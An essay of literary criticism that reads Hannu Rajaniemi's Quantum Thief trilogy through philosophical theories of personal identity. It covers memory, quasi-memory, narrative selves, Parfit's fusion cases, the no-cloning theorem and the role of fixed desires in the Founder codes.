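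Le Roi's cruelty does not affect whether he is Sernine. If he repented and took up architecture, he would resemble Sernine much more closely but have no better claim to be him. Jean's doubts about his name seem to confuse resemblance with identity. He may have lost too much to have the character of the thief he was, but the losses happened to him. A strict follower of Locke would say that neither man is Sernine, because neither remembers being him. But that conclusion leaves Sernine with no successor simply because he chose to forget, which makes forgetting look too much like dying.

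At the end of the novel, Jean releases an Archon that builds a Dilemma Prison around le Roi. Le Roi gives the master key to Isidore before the walls close.

### Borrowed and forged memories

While he still had the key, le Roi could have looked up far more about Sernine's years in the city than Jean can remember. Looking things up there feels like remembering them, so if that feeling were enough to make him Sernine, le Roi could have become Sernine by looking up those years.

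A defender of Locke would say that these aren't really le Roi's memories. But a memory is presumably his only if he himself did what he remembers, so the defender must already know who did it. Joseph Butler made this objection in 1736, arguing that memory can't define personal identity because genuine memory presupposes it.

In 1970, Sydney Shoemaker avoided the circularity with a broader notion, quasi-memory, which Parfit later took up. You have a quasi-memory of an experience if you seem to remember having it, somebody did have it, and your apparent memory depends on that experience in the right way. The person who had the experience doesn't have to be you. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember a storm in Venice, where she has never been. She can work out that the memory comes from Paul.

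The Oubliette is full of cases like Jane's. If Raymonde gives Jean a co-memory of an evening with Sernine, he has a quasi-memory of her experience of it. The co-memory tells him about his own past, but it links him psychologically to Raymonde. If he gets back a memory that Sernine stored himself, the link is to Sernine. If le Roi looks up one of Sernine's evenings, he may have a quasi-memory of it too. However vivid they are, the citizens' memories of the Revolution are not quasi-memories, because nobody lived through it.

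Quasi-memory removes the circularity and rules out forged memories, but it doesn't rule out le Roi. Parfit would have to exclude him by counting connections, since a few borrowed evenings fall far short of the half of a normal day's connections that Parfit requires for a strong link. If le Roi overwrote his whole mind with Sernine's, Parfit would have to treat the result as another continuation of Sernine. That seems acceptable, since hardly anything of le Roi would be left. The definition is less helpful to an ordinary citizen, who can't tell by introspection whether anybody ever had the experience she remembers.

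Marya Schechtman objected to quasi-memory in 1990, arguing that memories depend on the rest of the life they belong to. If Raymonde gave Jean her memory of being abandoned by him, with all her love and anger, he would be confused about who he was, since the man who had hurt him would be himself. Without those feelings, it would hardly be her memory. Schechtman's objection is persuasive for memories like this one, but less so for memories of the colour of a door or the number of a house.

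### Memories as a story

Schechtman set out her own theory in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). She thought philosophers had focused too much on whether a person at one time is the same as a person at another. People also want to know which actions and experiences are truly part of who someone is. She argues that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. They needn't write the story down or think about it often, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must broadly agree with the facts.

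Jean fails the requirement to explain himself when the ship asks about his crime. The people of the Oubliette can explain themselves fluently, but their explanations of the Revolution are false. Schechtman would still count them as persons, since her view allows for mistakes, but a forged past is less fully theirs than a real one would be.

Schechtman's theory connects Rajaniemi's themes for the first two books: "memory as a definition of identity", as he put it to the EU-China International Literary Festival, and the stories people tell themselves. For Schechtman, memories matter as material for a story. Her theory also explains why Sernine's plan was so unpromising. He tried to give his life story a better ending by removing the earlier parts, and the man he became couldn't say why he wanted what he wanted.

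The theory is less useful for telling Jean from le Roi. With enough material from the exomemory, le Roi could tell a fluent and detailed story in which he was Sernine. Schechtman could reply that the story is false, but she would need some other account of who Sernine was to show that.

Academic work on the novel has mostly examined what shapes a self. In the bachelor's thesis *Posthuman Identity and Memory in Hannu Rajaniemi's The Quantum Thief*, Lehto (2024) argues that a narrative built from memories shapes identity, and that people can change this narrative. Lehto adds that memories form in social surroundings, which fits a city where other people hold so many of a person's memories. Lehto also identifies a new fear in memory editing, because it works instantly. People normally revise their life stories over years and have time to object.

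Habib and Tahir (2025) go further in *Posthuman Identity and Gender in Hannu Rajaniemi's The Quantum Thief*, using the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's work to read Jean as a "non-unitary" subject, a self with no single core that technology, power and other people continually remake. This describes his experience well, but a man without a core can still be Sernine rather than le Roi, and their reading gives no way to decide which he is. They discuss only the first novel, and they make mistakes that affect their argument. They blame Jean's jailers for his amnesia, although he hid the memories himself, and they wrongly count the All-Defector as a version of him.

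Surridge asks whether anyone can have character without memory and doubts that the novel really answers the question. Isidore offers a small piece of evidence: he has none of Jean's memories, but he studies architecture, as Sernine might have wished, and steals Jean's Watch while saying goodbye to him.

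## Merged minds and the desires that keep a copy the same

Isidore shares Jean's habit of stealing, but people in *The Fractal Prince* can take on far more of somebody else. Much of the novel is set in Sirr, the last human city on Earth, where just hearing a story can let another mind in.

### How a story takes over a mind

Sirr stands among the ruins of older technology, beside a desert full of runaway nanomachines called wildcode. Its people live alongside jinni, human minds that have lost their bodies. Some jinni become body thieves. According to the Strange Horizons review, a body thief tells a story to an unsuspecting listener and enters the listener's mind through it. Tawaddud, a daughter of one of the city's elite families, uses the same method on jinni, telling them stories from her own life to get into their minds and learn what they know. Reactor's *A Quantum Conundrum* (2012) quotes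 a passage in which the thieves' stories are addictive, with "characters that insert themselves into your head and become you".

Rajaniemi took the idea from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). For Hofstadter, a self is a "strange loop" in which a brain builds a model of its owner, the model affects what the owner does, and the brain revises the model to match. This description doesn't limit the loop to one brain. As Rajaniemi told Jewell, people who deal with each other also model each other. Your model of a friend includes her model of you, which includes your model of her, and so on. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Hofstadter argued that a coarse version of his late wife's self lived on in his own brain.

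Rajaniemi calls these ideas "far-out", and he had to add to them to get a plot. A widower's mental model of his wife is sketchy, and he stays in charge of it, but Rajaniemi supposed that in the right conditions such a model could take control. Reimer's review of the second novel reconstructs the steps. The story works like a compressed file. Listening to it sets off a pattern of firing in the listener's brain, which unpacks into something that refers to itself. Each pass round the loop builds the pattern up further, until the brain is running a second mind.

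The second mind might not be the jinn. A story that takes an evening to tell can hold only a tiny fraction of a person. Compression helps if the listener's brain can fill in most of what is missing, but then most of the new mind comes from the listener. The person who wakes up in a stolen body might therefore be the victim, believing she is the thief.

The Aun raise a similar puzzle about Jean. They are the distant descendants of young Matjek's imaginary friends, who included a Princess, a Soldier, a Kraken and a Flower Prince. At the start of *The Causal Angel*, Jean admits that they make him uncomfortable, because they claim he is one of them and saved him from the wildcode. He reports the claim without accepting it, but Matjek takes him for the Flower Prince. If the Aun mean that a character left a child's mind and became a thief, their claim is a literal version of Hofstadter's idea,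 and Jean may once have had a host. They could also mean only that Jean fits the part, as any good trickster might.

### What survives a fusion

A body thief wants to replace somebody, but other people in Sirr live permanently entwined with a jinn. Reimer thinks this makes readers wonder whether a character's motives are her own or those of a stronger will. Derek Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) discusses a simpler case, in which two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious and a single person wakes up.

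Parfit has little trouble with memories, because the person who wakes can quasi-remember both lives. Desires are harder because they can conflict. If Parfit, who likes Palladio and intends to visit Venice, fused with someone who likes Giotto and intends to visit Padua, the resulting person would have both tastes and both plans. But if Parfit hated red hair and always voted Labour, while the other person loved red hair and always voted Conservative, the resulting person would be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter. Conflicting desires of equal strength cancel out, and if one is stronger, it survives but is weakened.

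As with the two Jeans, the person who wakes has an equal claim to be either of the people who fell asleep, but she can't be both. Parfit denied that this made fusion a kind of death. Many people welcome treatments that change some of their desires, and he thought only the very self-satisfied would call that dying. People also have as much control over a fusion as over a marriage, since they can choose a partner carefully or even try a "trial fusion" first. He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival must come in degrees.

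The comparison with marriage doesn't work for a body thief's victim, because she never chose a partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jinn wants her body with a strength of nine and she wants to keep it with a strength of two. By Parfit's arithmetic, the resulting person wants the jinn to have the body with a strength of seven, but she also has all the victim's memories. If survival is mostly a matter of memory, the victim has largely survived, though that would give her little comfort. Her case suggests that desires should count for more than memories in judging how much of a person is left after a merger.

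Consent doesn't help much if the partners are very unequal. Reimer describes pilgrims who travel to Venus so that the Sobornost can upload them and eventually make them mere thoughts of a greater god. They go willingly, but their wishes would hardly register in so large a mind.

The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that fusion is hard even to imagine. Parfit (1987) agreed that bizarre examples can be pointless when they remove the natural facts our concepts depend on, but said he used them to bring out people's beliefs about themselves. Rajaniemi's novel gives Gillett's objection some support. Its takeovers are easy to picture because one side wins, whereas a merged person who was indifferent to everything her two predecessors had disagreed about would be much harder to write.

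People who fuse lose least when they want the same things. Parfit also imagined creatures that fuse every autumn and divide every spring, until almost everyone alive descends from almost everyone who lived long before. A Sobornost copyclan could live like that and lose very little, as long as its members kept wanting the same things.

### Jewels that nobody can copy

People in a society of copies need a way to check who they are dealing with. The zoku rely on the no-cloning theorem, the rule that nothing can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

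No machine can copy every quantum state, because quantum processes are linear, which means they act on each part of a combination separately and combine the results. Suppose a machine could copy a particle in state 0, giving two particles in state 0, and could do the same for state 1. Given a particle in a superposition, which is a combination of 0 and 1, the machine would produce a combination of "both 0" and "both 1". Two true copies would also include the possibilities "0 and 1" and "1 and 0". The machine has instead produced an entangled pair, in which neither particle has a state of its own, and the original state is gone.

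A quantum state can still be moved. In *The Causal Angel*, Jean considers that Mieli's captors could have pushed her through a "Realmgate", which would turn her into quantum information, and sent her to Saturn at nearly the speed of light. No original would remain to dispute the traveller's claim to be Mieli. The zoku therefore avoid the problem of the two Jeans, because a person made of uncopyable states can't have a rival with an equally good claim. But having no rival doesn't make the traveller the same person as the woman who entered the gate. An exact quantum state also can't be what makes someone the same person from one day to the next, because it changes all the time.

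In Reimer's reading, the zoku hold a different theory, in which a person consists of her values and her relationships with the rest of the network. That theory accommodates change better, but it doesn't depend on quantum physics.

It also gives the group a lot of power over the person. Members earn entanglement by doing what others in the zoku ask for, and entanglement gives their own requests more weight, so the members with the most freedom are those who already want what the group wants. Jean uses a jewel somebody gave him to join the zoku that manages space traffic, then exploits this system. He secretly creates conflicts between ships' routes, earns entanglement for resolving them, and gets the zoku to send the ship carrying Mieli by a slower route. He happily says that the jewels "force them to follow the zoku volition". His own jewel shows that he has standing in the group, but not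 who he is or what he is up to.

### The Founder codes

The Sobornost rejects quantum technology, so its Founders prove who they are with Founder codes. Each code is a memory, but an impostor can't use it just by learning what happened and reciting it. Reimer describes the codes as specific configurations of a mind's essential core, which stay the same in every copy.

The codes known from the novels are all unpleasant. Sumanguru's is a memory of blood, fire, electricity, screaming children and enemies to destroy. Chen's is the livestreamed assassination of his father, which left him resolved to defeat death, the last enemy. A review of *The Fractal Prince* (Laz, 2013) also traces the motives of Chen, a godlike ruler, to a childhood trauma. The pellegrinis all carry Joséphine's last thought as she died and became an upload, a desperate wish that Jean would one day come back to her.

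In *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, Gwern Branwen notes that each of these memories fixes a desire. He borrows two questions from the television series *Babylon 5*, in which one ancient race asks people "Who are you?" and its enemies ask "What do you want?" Branwen argues that in the trilogy, the answer to the second question also answers the first. Anyone who wants what a Founder wants is, for the Founder's purposes, the same person, and the others can trust her as they would the original. Jean's password works the same way. It goes back to a poor boy in a desert jail cell who wanted to be free and was certain that "there is always a way out".

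The drawback is that an immortal can never change. If copies are free to develop, one will eventually want something else and stop being a pellegrini. So Joséphine must chase Jean forever, and Jean must keep stealing and running away from her.

Rajaniemi (2024) posted on 13 March 2024 that the review "perfectly nails the emotional core of the trilogy" and might be his favourite of all time. When a reader replied that the books had made them think about identity and purpose, he answered that this was "exactly the point". A 2010 interview, which Branwen quotes, shows that he had this theme in mind from the first book. In it he spoke of the "rules of identity" that imprison Lupin, and said that Lupin had created his identity for himself and "can no longer escape it". Rajaniemi's endorsement of the review is good evidence that the trilogy is about people trapped by what they want. It is weaker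 evidence that he thinks having the same desires makes two people the same person, because he praised the review's account of the emotional core and didn't comment on that argument.

### Sharing a desire and losing one

The reading fails as a theory of numerical identity. Many people share Chen's dream of ending death without becoming Chen. Branwen could reply that the desire has to come from Chen's particular memory of his father's assassination. But Chen was a boy before the assassination, when he had neither the memory nor the resolve, so a test based on that memory would exclude him.

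Suppose a pellegrini wakes up no longer caring about Jean. She remembers loving him, and her other memories and ambitions are unchanged. People who get over a lost lover don't usually think they have died, and it is hard to see why she should think so.

Branwen has an answer to both cases because from the start he asks only how anyone could maintain an identity "pragmatically, as a security matter", when thieves can copy keys and extract passwords. On this view, the pellegrini who got over Jean is still alive, but the rest of her clan should no longer trust her with their plans.

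Even for that purpose, wanting the same thing isn't always enough. Kant retold a joke about Francis I of France, who said that he and his rival Charles V agreed perfectly because both wanted Milan. Every pellegrini wants Jean to come back to her. If only one Jean were available, two pellegrinis would have good reason to distrust each other. The chens have less reason for distrust, because they can all enjoy the end of death. A good actor could also pass for a copy. In Sirr, Jean passes himself off as a Sobornost envoy whom Reactor calls "Sumanguru (or someone wearing his face)".

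The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would have questioned whether a desire one can't give up is a prison. He described a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child, but finds she can't. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. The mother can't help caring, but she doesn't want to be able to stop, so the limit on her will is her own. By contrast, an addict who hates his craving is moved by it against his will.

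This distinction sorts the characters better than Branwen's single category. Joséphine seems like the mother, since nothing suggests she wants to stop loving Jean. Jean is closer to the addict, because he has tried to stop being a thief. The zoku elder in the third novel is closer still. According to Branwen, the elder wants a way out of the zoku to be free to want something other than its success. If so, the elder's deepest desire can't be just for the zoku's success.

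Frankfurt agreed that losing such a commitment could end a person in some sense. He thought that Agamemnon betrayed something essential to himself when he was forced to choose between his daughter and his army, and that the man he had been no longer existed. This is a claim about character, since Agamemnon lived on after the choice.

### Changing without dying

Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher, accepts the change that a Founder code exists to prevent. He expects that someone who lived long enough would become a different person, and he doesn't mind, as long as he endorses every step. Parfit had imagined beings like this, with everlasting bodies and slowly changing minds. They would have some reason to call themselves immortal, but he thought they would do better to talk about a series of selves, and say of something in the distant past, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier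 self." The speaker would decide where one self ends and the next begins.

Sandberg's condition isn't strict enough for these novels. Each step changes the self who decides whether to endorse the next, so if a zoku jewel slowly changed its owner's desires, she could approve of every step. She would also need some protection against other people choosing the steps for her.

The third novel also draws on an idea that could supply a better standard, which Reimer recognises as "coherent extrapolated volition". This is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. A Founder code instead preserves what somebody wanted at one terrible moment. Joséphine might not have wished for centuries of pursuit if she had known they would drive Jean away. A pellegrini who gave up the chase for that reason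 could claim to be more faithful to Joséphine than her sisters.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term future, goes further than Sandberg and says that in an important sense a new person replaces him at every moment. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality, relationships and projects. His view preserves the most convincing part of Branwen's reading, that people with the same purposes have a reason to care about each other, but it allows those purposes to change. A friend can take up new interests without becoming a stranger, and concern for a future self could likewise fade gradually as the projects diverge. Karnofsky's view is more attractive for the pellegrini who has got over Jean, although she would still be a security risk.

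### The door

The Kaminari jewel requires pure motives, so, as Branwen points out, people who can't change what they want have to find somebody else to use it. Chen has his childhood self in mind, while Joséphine relies on Mieli, whom she has shaped but left with free will. Jean tries to change himself instead. He gets rid of his past and arranges his own imprisonment, because the Dilemma Prison may be the one place that can turn him into a kinder thief. He must have thought that something of him would survive the loss of his old desires, since otherwise the plan was suicide.

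At the start of the third novel, Isidore asks Jean why he is trying so hard to save Mieli when he could go anywhere. Jean realises that he could be anyone, which frightens him, and he wonders what he has left "except promises". He answers that rescuing her is "the kind of thing that Jean le Flambeur would do", and once he has a plan he feels like himself again. The scene fits Branwen's argument well, since having something to want gives Jean back his sense of who he is. But he wants to keep a promise to a dead ship, which isn't obviously what the old thief would have wanted.

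The jewel creates new universes. The Sobornost's is classical, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't apply there and anything can in principle be copied. The zoku get one that is even better for games. Every le Flambeur gets a door, even those still in the Prison.

The Archons have altered the prisoners in different ways, and some are presumably still shooting their neighbours. If the door were a reward for reform, many of them wouldn't deserve it. But they can all still want to get out, and by that standard the ending treats them all as Jean. The thief who walks towards the door does so "as he knew he would", which Branwen's reading also predicts.

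Rajaniemi doesn't say what is on the other side of the door. The ending confirms the reading up to that point, but the reading may no longer apply to Jean beyond it. Joséphine could get Jean back and still want him, but a prisoner who has really escaped no longer needs a way out. If the door leads to freedom, Jean will have to find something else to want.
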